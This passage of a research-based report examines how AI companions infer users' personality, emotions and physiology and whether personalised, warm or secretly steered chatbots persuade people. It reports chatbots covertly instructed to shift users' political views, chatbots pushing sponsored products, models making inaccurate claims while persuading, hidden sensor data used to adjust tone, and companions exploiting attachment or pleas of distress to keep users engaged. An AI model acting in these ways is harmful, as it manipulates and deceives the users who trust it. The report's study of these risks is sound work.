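*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) reported weaker results. The researchers gave three models transcripts of interviews in which 555 adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The best correlation for any trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any of the other four. When the researchers ran one model three times on the same transcripts, it gave nearly the same scores each time, so a check for consistency alone would not have revealed how inaccurate the scores were.

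The questionnaires may explain part of the gap between the two conversation studies. Zhu and colleagues used one with only two questions per trait, which gives a noisy score that even an accurate judge of personality could not match closely. Peters and colleagues used 60 questions. The interviewers in the weaker study also followed a fixed script instead of steering towards personality. Correlations were highest with about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of transcript and did not improve with the full interview. A companion with months of conversation might do better, but none of these studies followed anyone for that long, and all of them used models that are now out of date.

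### What a correlation of 0.3 means for one person

Suppose a companion company has 1,000 users and wants to divide them into a more extraverted half and a less extraverted half. If the estimated and true scores both follow bell curves and are related in the standard way (a bivariate normal distribution), the share of people who land in the wrong half depends only on the correlation r:

share in the wrong half = arccos(r) / π

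For r = 0.3, arccos(0.3) is 1.266 radians, and dividing by π gives 0.403. The company would put about 403 of its 1,000 users in the wrong half, while tossing a coin would misplace 500. Applying the formula to the average correlations gives:

| Source of the estimate | Correlation | Share in the wrong half |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 50% |
| Chat with a plain assistant | 0.12 | 46% |
| Getting-to-know-you chat | 0.22 | 43% |
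| Facebook posts | 0.29 | 41% |
| Secret personality assessment | 0.44 | 35% |

Even if the company acted only on its most extreme estimates, it would still misjudge some users. If estimated and actual extraversion have a correlation of 0.3, a user whose estimate is two standard deviations above average, roughly the top 2%, has about a 26% chance of being less extraverted than the typical user.

People aren't necessarily much better at judging personality. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared people's own personality scores with ratings by others who knew them. The correlation was about 0.58 for spouses and about 0.27 for work colleagues, which is close to the 0.3 for a chatbot that has read someone's posts. A statistical model that used only people's Facebook Likes reached 0.56, so software can do better than 0.3 with the right data.

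### Using what people plainly say

Personality estimates may matter less than they seem to, because users tell a companion so much directly. Dana can tell Wren that she slept badly or hates supplements, so Wren doesn't need her neuroticism score to find out. Her own words are also better evidence of what she might buy than a trait only loosely related to buying.

The models in the interview study did somewhat better on concrete behaviour than on abstract traits, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that language models may be better at detecting explicit signs of behaviour than hidden psychological qualities. The ChatGPT memories also stayed fairly close to what people had said. Dash and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to check each memory against the user's conversations. It classified 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported.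 In one weakly supported case, ChatGPT recorded that a user liked Nirvana after the user asked for similar bands.

That is probably a safe guess about music, but the same kind of guess could be badly wrong on other subjects. Someone who asks about symptoms of depression may be worried about a brother, and people also joke, exaggerate and write fiction with chatbots. Even a sincere statement can go out of date. Dana may hate supplements only because the last one upset her stomach. A careful companion would ask her, and it has plenty of chances to do so.

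### Emotion in text and voice

Mood changes faster than personality and is more useful for deciding when to bring up a product. Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, tested how well language models can recognise mood in writing. They collected about 33,700 Reddit posts whose writers had named their own feelings, hid the emotion words and asked 14 models to fill them in. GPT-4o chose the writer's exact word 31% of the time.

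That measure is strict, since it counts "angry" as wrong when the writer put "furious". The researchers therefore also broke each word into eight basic emotions, plus whether it was positive or negative. GPT-4o matched the writer on all of these dimensions in 39% of cases, or 44% after seeing four similar posts as examples. Giving it another 1,000 words of context made almost no difference. The models also tended to understate feelings, for example by predicting "afraid" when the writer was terrified.

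Some of these mistakes may not matter much. Three emotion experts read 213 posts on which GPT-4o and the writer disagreed, without knowing which word was whose. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89, and they often disagreed with one another. A companion rarely needs to distinguish "stressed" from "overwhelmed" to decide whether to offer comfort. The test also hid the writer's own emotion word, which is the most useful evidence. In a real conversation, the system can read "exhausted" when the user types it.

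Voice is harder to assess because researchers rarely know what the speaker felt. The usual test uses MSP-Podcast, a collection of natural speech from podcasts. At least five people listen to each clip and choose an emotion, and the test leaves out clips on which they cannot agree, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025). A system that does well can therefore predict the emotion listeners hear, which may differ from what the speaker feels. The test also doesn't measure how well the system handles ambiguous speech, which a companion would hear every day.

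Systems that infer emotion from voice still score low. *Audio System One Model* (2026) presents a specialised system that reached an F1 score of 0.38, where 1 is perfect and both missed emotions and false alarms lower the score. The best general-purpose audio model scored 0.31 without extra training. The general models' probability estimates matched listeners' votes less closely than a fixed answer based on how common each emotion is. Speed is not an obstacle, since the specialised system can answer twenty questions about a clip in 13 milliseconds. An earlier version scored 0.40 when it also received a transcript, so the words added a little information beyond tone.

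### Do faces show feelings?

A companion with camera access could also watch the user's face, but scientists have argued for more than a century over what faces reveal about emotion. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (Simhon, Meiran and colleagues, 2025) describes the main positions. Charles Darwin, and later the psychologist Paul Ekman, held that particular emotions have their own expressions, so that fear looks different from disgust. Supporters of the "core affect" view think faces reveal only how pleasant a feeling is and how aroused the person is. On the most sceptical view, the body shows only arousal.

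Ekman's evidence came partly from people in remote communities who, given a short list of emotions, matched photographs of faces to the same ones Westerners chose. In later studies, people from such communities described the faces in their own words, and they did not agree with Westerners about specific emotions. They still agreed about pleasantness and arousal, which is often enough to pick the expected answer from a list.

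*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* summarises a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The correlation between feeling one of six basic emotions and making the expected face was 0.31 on average. People made the expected face only about 22% of the times they felt the emotion, so software that relies on scowls to detect anger would miss most of it.

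The best evidence on the other side comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gathered 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short videos and reporting what they felt. The average facial reaction to a video strongly predicted the average reported feeling, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, but predictions from individual reactions were only modestly accurate. Participants had been told to use their faces expressively, after some people in pilot studies said they had held back. Cowen's affiliation on the paper is Hume AI, which develops emotion-sensitive voice AI.

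These findings are compatible. Averaging over many viewers cancels out personal habits of expression, much as averaging over many brains helps to forecast a market. A companion analyzes only one person's face, so it has to account for that person's habits.

Better sensors can recover more information from faces. Simhon and colleagues used ordinary, near-infrared and thermal camera recordings of 110 students who watched emotional videos with their heads on a chin rest. Software given four seconds of each recording correctly identified which of five kinds of video the student was watching in 44% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. In their analysis, pleasantness and arousal could not fully explain the result, which supports the idea that faces carry more specific information. But some of that information comes from blood flow and skin temperature, and most phones have no thermal camera.

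Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, write that researchers have often confused the ability to recognise an expression with the ability to tell what someone feels. Most traditional research used posed faces, where the person need not have felt anything. A product that does well on posed photographs may therefore misread a tired person looking at a phone. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025) reports that general models that can process video also do worse than specialised emotion systems. For now, a companion could use a face as a hint that someone is upset, but it would learn more by asking.

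### Headbands, headsets and rings

A few research teams have connected chatbots to the kinds of sensors that neuromarketers use. Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroChat*, built a tutor that adapts to readings from an EEG headband sold to consumers. It calculates an engagement score from the strength of three bands of brain waves:

E = β / (α + θ)

Beta waves (β) are the fastest of the three and tend to increase during mental effort, while alpha (α) and theta (θ) are more common in relaxed or drowsy people. The system first finds each user's lowest and highest scores during two minutes of relaxation and two minutes of a word game. It then works as follows:

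1. While the user reads a reply, the software averages the engagement score over the last 15 seconds and places it on the user's own scale.
2. When the user starts typing, the software freezes the score, because movement disturbs the signal.
3. It adds the score to the user's message, where the user can't see it.
4. GPT-4 Turbo adjusts the depth and style of its answer, following instructions about what the score means.

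In a test with 24 people, this tutor produced higher engagement than an ordinary chatbot, both on the EEG measure and in people's own ratings, but they did not learn more. An engagement score also has the weakness of any reverse inference, since a high score can mean confusion as well as interest. Baradari and colleagues cite earlier research in which the medical students with the highest scores were the ones struggling with the task. In another experiment from the MIT Media Lab, 50 people wearing headbands studied nuclear safety with different chatbots. An adaptive version produced the most EEG engagement, but people learned more from an unrestricted chatbot.

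In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a virtual-reality headset to measure people's heart rate and pupil size as they talked with GPT-4 Turbo. After each turn, software gave the model data on how much these had varied. The model's instructions were to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. In a preliminary test, expert judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 judgments when the model had both the data and the instructions, but in only 38 of 252 when it had the instructions alone. GPT-4 Turbo was clearly responding to the data, but Wei and colleagues caution that this doesn't show it read emotions correctly. The result also doesn't show whether the adaptation made the chatbot more persuasive.

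Smart rings can monitor people for longer. In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a stress-support chatbot access to data from an Oura ring, which records sleep, heart rate and activity. Software compared each day with the wearer's own average and described the changes in plain sentences for the chatbot. In a four-week study of 60 adults, people whose chatbot had ring data praised its personalisation three times as often as those whose chatbot remembered only conversations. Their reported stress fell by 14.2%, compared with 3.6% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant and the researchers had not assigned people to the groups at random.

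If Dana had worn a smart ring, Wren could have detected her four hours of sleep without her mentioning it. How she felt about it would be harder to infer, because bodily signs of stress correspond only weakly to feelings of stress, as Shimgekar and colleagues note.

Companies have sold voice-based stress detectors for decades, mostly to police forces as lie detectors. In 2007 Kelly Damphousse and colleagues reported testing two such programs on people recently arrested in Oklahoma. The researchers asked them about recent drug use and checked their answers with urine tests. The programs caught about 15% of the lies. Amazon later brought voice analysis to consumers with its Halo wristband, which rated how positive and energetic the wearer sounded. It stopped supporting the product in 2023.

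The EEG tutor, the headset system and the ring chatbot are all research projects, and the MIT Media Lab is still looking for learning platforms to work with on NeuroChat. Lachman (2026) writes in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* that some vendors suggest their AI can gauge emotions from text, voice or faces. It is unclear whether any consumer companion feeds heart rate, brain waves or similar signals to its language model. The hardware would not be much of an obstacle, since many people already wear a watch or ring that can share data with phone apps.

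### Why people confide in a companion

A companion learns most from what people tell it, so getting them to talk may be more useful than any sensor. People talk partly because they expect a machine not to judge them. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had people answer a virtual interviewer's health questions. Some believed a computer was running the interviewer, and others believed a person was controlling it from another room. Those who believed it was automated were less afraid of revealing things and showed more sadness.

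Warmth may also lead people to reveal more. Psychologists have long described intimacy as a cycle in which one person reveals something, the other responds with understanding, and the first feels safe enough to reveal more. People may follow this pattern with a computer too. In 2000 Youngme Moon found that consumers gave a computer more intimate answers when it first offered some information about itself, such as how fast its processor was. Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues reported in 2020 that people who used a chatbot for three weeks answered sensitive questions in more depth if it shared supposed feelings and experiences of its own.

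When Wren says it is worried about Dana, the message may comfort her, and it may also lead her to explain what is keeping her awake. The system can then save her explanation.

### What memory adds

A chatbot's memory can encourage people to open up more. In 2024, Eunkyung Jo and colleagues reported that users of a phone chatbot that checked on people living alone disclosed more about their health when it remembered earlier calls. Without such a feature, interest can fade. In 2021, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis reported on 118 people who talked with Mitsuku, an older scripted chatbot, seven times over three weeks. Their sense of friendship with it was weak and declined over that period.

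Repeated sessions also make the data more useful. The system can infer little from one late-night message, since the person may just work late, but a late message after months of early nights could be significant. The system can also test its guesses, as Wren did with the gummies.

But a wrong guess can stay in the user model for a long time. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tracked what several models stored about two simulated users over eight rounds of conversation. The models were instructed to keep earlier details, so some build-up was inevitable. Still, no model withdrew an inference in response to a later contradiction by the user. GPT-5.5 inferred early that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept that note even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

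Two invented users are too few to show how often this happens. But *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports that real users complain of inaccurate memories that turn up in the wrong context, and that some want to edit the memories themselves. Such corrections would also make the user model more accurate for anyone trying to sell them something.

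## Whether messages fitted to the person persuade better

An accurate user model helps a seller only if messages written with it persuade better than messages written without it. The evidence that they do is weaker than the concern about them suggests. A chatbot can change people's minds in one conversation, but in the largest experiment on this question, it was almost as persuasive when it had no prior information about them. Personal information seems to help more when it is relevant to the decision. The evidence for matching messages to personality comes mostly from asking people what they think of advertisements.

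Suppose Dana buys the lavender pillow spray after Wren recommends it. Any fluent chatbot might have persuaded her, or she may have bought it because the message mentioned her bad night and her new job. Or Wren may have written in a way that suits anxious people like Dana. Studies often fail to separate these explanations, although each needs a different test. Researchers can test whether a chatbot persuades at all by comparing it with a chat about something else, or with a human persuader. To test whether personalising helps, they have to compare the same chatbot with and without the personal information. To show that personality matters, they need to compare a message matched to someone's traits with an equally good one that isn't matched.

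### Psychological targeting before chatbots

In the best-known test of matching, *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook. Advertisers could not select users by personality, but they could select them by their Likes. The researchers therefore used a database of people's Likes and personality test scores to pick Likes that tended to go with a trait, such as liking the science-fiction series *Stargate*, which went with introversion.

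In the largest campaign, a British beauty retailer showed women ads written for either extraverts or introverts. The ads reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. When the ad matched the audience's personality, about 151 people per million bought something, compared with 98 per million when it didn't. That is 54% more purchases, but only one extra purchase for every 19,000 people reached. The difference could still matter to the retailer, which paid about £8 in advertising for each purchase with matched ads and between £10 and £16 with mismatched ones. Matching made no difference to how many people clicked, so the difference in sales must have arisen after people reached the shop's website.

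In a second campaign, for a crossword app, people who saw ads matched to their level of openness had 31% higher odds of installing the app. The effect came mainly from people low in openness.

These two campaigns compared matched ads with ads written for the opposite personality, so part of the difference may come from the wrong ad putting people off. The third campaign used a better comparison, the company's usual ad. It promoted a puzzle game to a mostly introverted audience with either that ad ("Ready? FIRE!") or a soothing one that began "Phew! Hard day?" The soothing ad led 0.37% of people to install the game, against 0.32% for the usual one. But the researchers didn't show the soothing ad to a group of extraverts, so it may simply have been a better ad. They reported further analyses suggesting that this was not the whole explanation.

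Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in 2018. Within the audience an advertiser chooses, Facebook's software learns who is likely to respond to each ad and shows it to more people like them. Two ads aimed at the same group of introverts can therefore reach different people within it, and a difference in sales may reflect who saw each ad instead of what it said. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues agreed that such software can threaten the validity of field studies but argued that it was unlikely to explain their pattern of results. Because the campaigns did not randomly assign people to ads, they remain suggestive evidence about real purchases, which few later studies have measured.

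### Ads written for one personality

Language models removed one practical obstacle to this kind of targeting, the need for people to write every version of an ad. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT and an earlier model write ads and political appeals for people with particular traits or values. The prompts were simple, such as asking for an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, 20 of the 33 effects tested were statistically significant. People generally preferred ads written for their own level of openness or extraversion, but matching ads to agreeableness had no reliable effect.

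The last sub-study came closest to what a companion might do. The researchers already had personality scores for 297 people, and ChatGPT wrote each person an ad based on their most extreme trait. Someone low in conscientiousness, for instance, saw an ad for a weekend in Rome that promised sleeping in and no schedules. Among people rating their first ad, those who saw a personalised one said they would pay $117 more for the trip than those who saw a generic one. When each person rated both ads, the gap was $58. For a pair of Nike sneakers, the personalised ad had no significant advantage in either comparison.

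Nobody paid for anything in these studies. The evidence that matching had an effect was weaker for the prices participants named than for their ratings of how persuasive an ad was. In one preregistered sub-study, where each person saw only one version of an ad, matching had no significant effect on the price they named.

The researchers also knew people's personalities from a questionnaire, whereas a companion would usually have to guess. In another sub-study, people were willing to pay $33 more for an iPhone advertised to extraverts for each standard deviation they scored higher on extraversion. If a companion's estimate of extraversion has a correlation of 0.3 with the questionnaire score, and carries no other information about what someone will pay, each standard deviation of the estimate would predict only about $10 more (0.3 × $33).

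A wrong guess can also do harm. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* tested appeals for donations that were generic, personalised to the reader's demographic group, or personalised to the wrong group. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that correct personalisation raised donations in one of its two studies, while the wrong kind did worse than a generic appeal in both. Whether a company should personalise then depends on how often it guesses wrong. If it misjudges a share w of its users, gains b from a match and loses c from a mismatch, its average gain over a generic message is:

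average gain = (1 − w) × b − w × c

If w, the share of users the system misclassifies, is 40%, personalised messages persuade better on average than a generic one only if a match gains more than two-thirds of what a mismatch loses. That is roughly the error rate when a system splits users into halves using predicted scores that correlate at 0.3 with their true scores. A sensible system would send the generic message whenever it was unsure, which would reduce the losses from mismatches but also mean that fewer people got a personalised message.

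### GPT-4 in a debate

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can reply to the person it is trying to persuade. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personal data make arguments more persuasive in 600 short online debates with 900 people. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant on a proposition, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned sides at random, so participants might have to defend a view they did not hold. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

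GPT-4 with the six facts was the most persuasive opponent. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such facts. When personalised GPT-4 and a human differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Human opponents who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

This result does not prove that personalisation works, because it compares a personalised machine with an unpersonalised human. Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates the effect of personalisation. The original paper reported a significant difference in that comparison, with a p-value of 0.04. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported that this value came from a calculation error and that the correct value was 0.07. Personal data raised the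 odds of greater agreement by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase.

Odds are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them. If a share p of people would reach some level of agreement after debating plain GPT-4, and personal data multiply the odds by OR, the new share is:

new share = OR × p / (1 − p + OR × p)

If p is 50%, an odds ratio of 1.487 raises it to 59.8%, a gain of about 10 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 19. Ten points would be a large effect, but the experiment was too small to distinguish it from no effect.

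### Facts did more than personal data

A much larger experiment could detect small effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers personalised the models in three ways. Some models received the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. Others had been trained on conversations labelled with this information and nine further facts, such as age and party. In the third version, a second model used all this information to choose each reply.

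On average, personalisation moved people an extra 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method in any of the studies added more than 1 point. The interval excludes zero, so the effect is real, but it is tiny. It also fits within the wide interval from the GPT-4 debates, so the experiments conflict much less than their headlines suggest. The two figures measure slightly different things, however. The debate figure concerns the share of people who reach a level of agreement, while the 0.43 points is the average distance people move along a scale.

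Several other changes mattered more:

| Change to the chatbot | Extra movement on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, all methods | 0.4 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect (open models) | 2.3 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |

The instruction to use facts beat seven other prompts, including ones based on storytelling and on appeals to the user's moral values. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. By that measure, knowing a person's opinions, reasons and background added about as much persuasion as one or two extra claims. The claims did not have to be accurate to persuade. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78%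 to 62%. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, though, so the errors were probably a by-product of making more claims.

At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one predicted to persuade most. This resembles the idea of having a companion draft ten replies and send the one with the best predicted brain response, but here the predictions came from a model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations in which people had reported how far they changed their minds. The method raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. A company that records what users buy could presumably train a similar model on purchases, without brain data or personality scores.

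So a chatbot that doesn't personalise can still be a strong persuader, though how strong depends on the comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between language models and human persuaders (standardised difference g = 0.02). The results varied widely between studies, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Only one of the 12 comparisons involved personalised messages, and it came from the GPT-4 debates, so the meta-analysis provides almost no evidence about personalisation.

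*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) pooled 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people and found that newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, changed political attitudes more than human experts did. The experts included professional political canvassers.

### Warmth, style and personal context

AI companions are usually warm and often mention what they know about the user. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested the effect of both on 407 people in Britain. Participants read about an invented city that needed flood barriers, where experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. It used the same arguments with everyone, but its style varied. The warm version greeted people, praised their questions and used emojis. The contextualised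 version explained the arguments with analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies.

The plain assistant, which had neither warmth nor contextualisation, was the most persuasive. With either feature alone, the assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less, on a scale from 0 to 100. An assistant with both was roughly as persuasive as the plain one. Neither feature significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant or detectably changed their decisions. With every version, more than half of the people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

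The two habits were rather crude here. An assistant that announces it will explain flood defences in terms of someone's background in nursing may sound like a salesperson feigning familiarity. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and the extra words contained nothing about the budget. A few emojis from a stranger are also a weak imitation of months of affectionate talk. Still, Yazan and colleagues showed that adding warmth and personal references to a message does not automatically make it more persuasive.

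Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, got a different result with stocks. They asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. For some participants, the AI adapted its style to their personality, for example by writing with more enthusiasm to extraverts. For others, it tied its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as age, income, household and occupation. It did both for a third group and neither for a fourth.

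With personal context, 59% of people changed their ranking of the stocks, compared with 35% without it, and they also moved closer to the ranking the AI defended. Matching the AI's style to personality was associated with a smaller rise, from 41% to 53%, which was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. However, personal context had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to invest in the stocks, and no money was at stake.

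A likely reason context worked for stocks but backfired for flood barriers is that an investor's age and income can bear on how much risk to take, while a person's hobby has no bearing on a city's flood budget. A good financial adviser would also ask about age and income. In this experiment, however, the researchers had assigned the AI a ranking in advance, without regard to who the participant was. Its arguments sounded like advice fitted to the person, but it would have used the same person's age and income to argue for company A or company C, depending on the ranking.

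People who heard these personal arguments did not rate the AI as more trustworthy, likeable or intelligent, although they reported feeling more influenced. Wei and colleagues describe the reverse in earlier experiments, where a chatbot's emotional language or personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how much they gave to charity. A companion company that surveyed its users about trust could therefore miss an effect on their decisions, or infer one that wasn't there.

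### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments used the word "personalised" for very different things:

| Study | What the system used | Compared with | Result of personalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues (beauty ads) | Facebook Likes linked to extraversion | Ad for the opposite trait | 151 purchases per million instead of 98 |
| Matz and colleagues (Rome ads) | Personality questionnaire | Generic ad | $117 higher stated price |
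| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Same model without them | About 10 points, but possibly none |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions, reasons and background | Same models without them | 0.4 points |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work, studies or hobbies | Same assistant without them | About 7 points less persuasive in a neutral tone |
| Rahman and colleagues | Circumstances and values | Same AI without them | 59% changed their ranking instead of 35% |

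More data did not reliably produce a larger effect. The political models had far more data about each person than the Facebook advertisers did, but it made their messages little more persuasive. Relevance explains the pattern better. Someone who loves nightlife learns something useful from an ad that describes Rome's bars, and there are many true things to say about Rome. Fewer facts about a person bear on the case for or against a tax. This difference may also explain why the sneakers did worse than the holiday, a possibility Matz and colleagues raise.

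The format also matters. An ad can use only what its writer already knew about the reader, while in a conversation even a chatbot with no stored information soon learns the user's opinion and objections and can respond to them. The political experiment therefore measured what *advance* knowledge adds when people are already explaining themselves. That effect may be close to zero because the plain chatbot was already adapting. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

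Without an unpersonalised comparison, researchers can easily credit personalisation with persuasion that may have other causes. Yazan and colleagues describe political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which every chatbot used the participants' stated preferences. A post hoc analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. But when a further experiment added a group whose chatbot did not personalise, the difference between the groups was not significant.

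Most of this research concerns politics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticises earlier work for concentrating on public policy and on participants in the United States and Britain. Political opinions are often tied to a person's identity and party, while few people have a settled view on a product such as pillow spray. Buying something also costs money, unlike agreeing with a statement. Shopping conversations therefore need their own experiments. In one, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot told to promote sponsored products steered most participants towards them.

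Studies also measure persuasion in different ways, and asking people how persuasive they find a message is the easiest but least informative. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a set of four British studies with samples of 440 to 804 people, used such ratings and found that political ads scored higher when they matched the participant's personality. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that the advantage remained after people were warned about the targeting. But the first paper cites a meta-analysis in which such ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with people's attitudes or intentions. Ratings therefore account for only about a sixth of the variation in what people think or plan to do, and their link to what people actually do is even less direct.

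Changing people's attitudes may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. People who learned more from the conversation changed their attitudes more, but were no more likely to sign. The advantage of factual arguments in the political experiment may therefore not extend to purchases, where a companion's encouragement or a well-timed request could matter more.

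A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in the political experiment still showed between 36% and 42% of their original change of opinion. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a short chat still affected moral judgements two weeks later, but the study had only about 50 participants and a p-value of 0.043, so the result needs repeating. Neither finding shows whether personalised messages have longer-lasting effects than plain ones.

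### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Almost all of these participants had no history with the chatbot, and most talked to it once, for pay, about a subject the researchers had chosen. A companion can learn over months what works on a user, and it can time a message for a moment such as Dana's sleepless night. None of the experiments above tested whether messages persuade better when a system times them to the user's mood or draws on a long record of that user's reactions.

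*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a months-long field experiment with 3,160 people recruited to a chatbot platform. They used it normally for four weeks so that they would grow familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, some of them talked with a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion.

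Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by one open conversation on the topic in a survey. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the secret campaign moved a person from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile, while the open conversation moved them to the 64th. The researchers explain the difference by saying that the chatbot persuaded people well once it started, but that people seldom raised anything that gave it an opening.

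This is the best available evidence against the idea that a chatbot can slowly and secretly talk its users into anything. How far it applies to selling is less certain. People rarely bring up basic income on their own, but they often talk to a companion about tiredness, loneliness, food, money and clothes, and there are products to sell for each of these. Wren, for example, did not have to steer Dana towards sleep. A company can also choose which of its users' regular topics to use for selling, while the researchers had to use one subject for everyone.

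The experiment also used an ordinary chatbot, and four weeks may create little of the fondness people develop for a companion. Knowing a lot about someone and being close to them could have separate effects. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes earlier research in which an AI that behaved as though it wanted a relationship had some effect on people's attachment to it, while personalisation made no difference to how appealing people found the AI or to their social and emotional health. If that holds for companions in general, Dana's affection for Wren may come less from the notes about her sleep than from the way Wren talks to her.

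## How attachment to a companion gives it influence

If Dana is fond of Wren because of the way Wren talks to her, that fondness could lead her to chat later into the night, put off deleting the app, or follow Wren's advice more readily. Experiments show that a chatbot's manner can create a modest attachment within a month, and that certain replies to a goodbye keep people chatting for another minute or so. There is much less evidence that attachment changes what people buy or believe.

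### Politeness towards machines

People apply their social habits to computers at least some of the time. In an experiment that Clifford Nass and colleagues published in 1999, people rated a computer tutor more kindly when they gave the rating on the tutor's own computer than on a different one, much as they might soften their criticism of a colleague who was in the room. People may also return help from a computer. B. J. Fogg and Nass reported in 1997 that participants did more of a tedious task for a computer that had just helped them than for another computer.

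Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2023 and found no such effect. She suggested that people apply social rules to a technology while it is new and stop as they get used to it. Politeness towards chatbots could fade in the same way, although a chatbot's fluent answers give people far more reason to treat it as a person than a desktop computer did.

Some people also respond to a machine's plea for help. In 2018 Aike Horstmann and colleagues asked volunteers to switch off a small humanoid robot. The robot begged 43 of them not to, and 13 of those left it on. Reminding people that they are dealing with a machine may not change this much. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas (2026), in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that nearly all users know they are talking to an AI but still respond to it socially.

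### From politeness to attachment

In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how television viewers came to feel they knew performers who didn't know them, and called the effect "parasocial". An AI companion replies to its users and can ask each of them individually for attention, which a celebrity can't do with every fan.

De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that some users are attached to companions in the sense psychologists use for close relationships. People who are attached to someone try to stay close to them, suffer when apart from them, turn to them for comfort, and gain the confidence to go out and do things. In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, and only family members ranked higher. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship they were asked about. Replika users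 also expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. The evidence is weakest that companions give users the confidence to go out and do things.

De Freitas adds that a companion may draw on the user's wish to give care as well as the wish to receive it. People want to look after someone who seems distressed, so when a companion claims to be lonely or hurt, leaving means both losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need help. This is a plausible account of why users might find it hard to leave, but De Freitas presents its main consequences as predictions for others to test.

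### Creating attachment in an experiment

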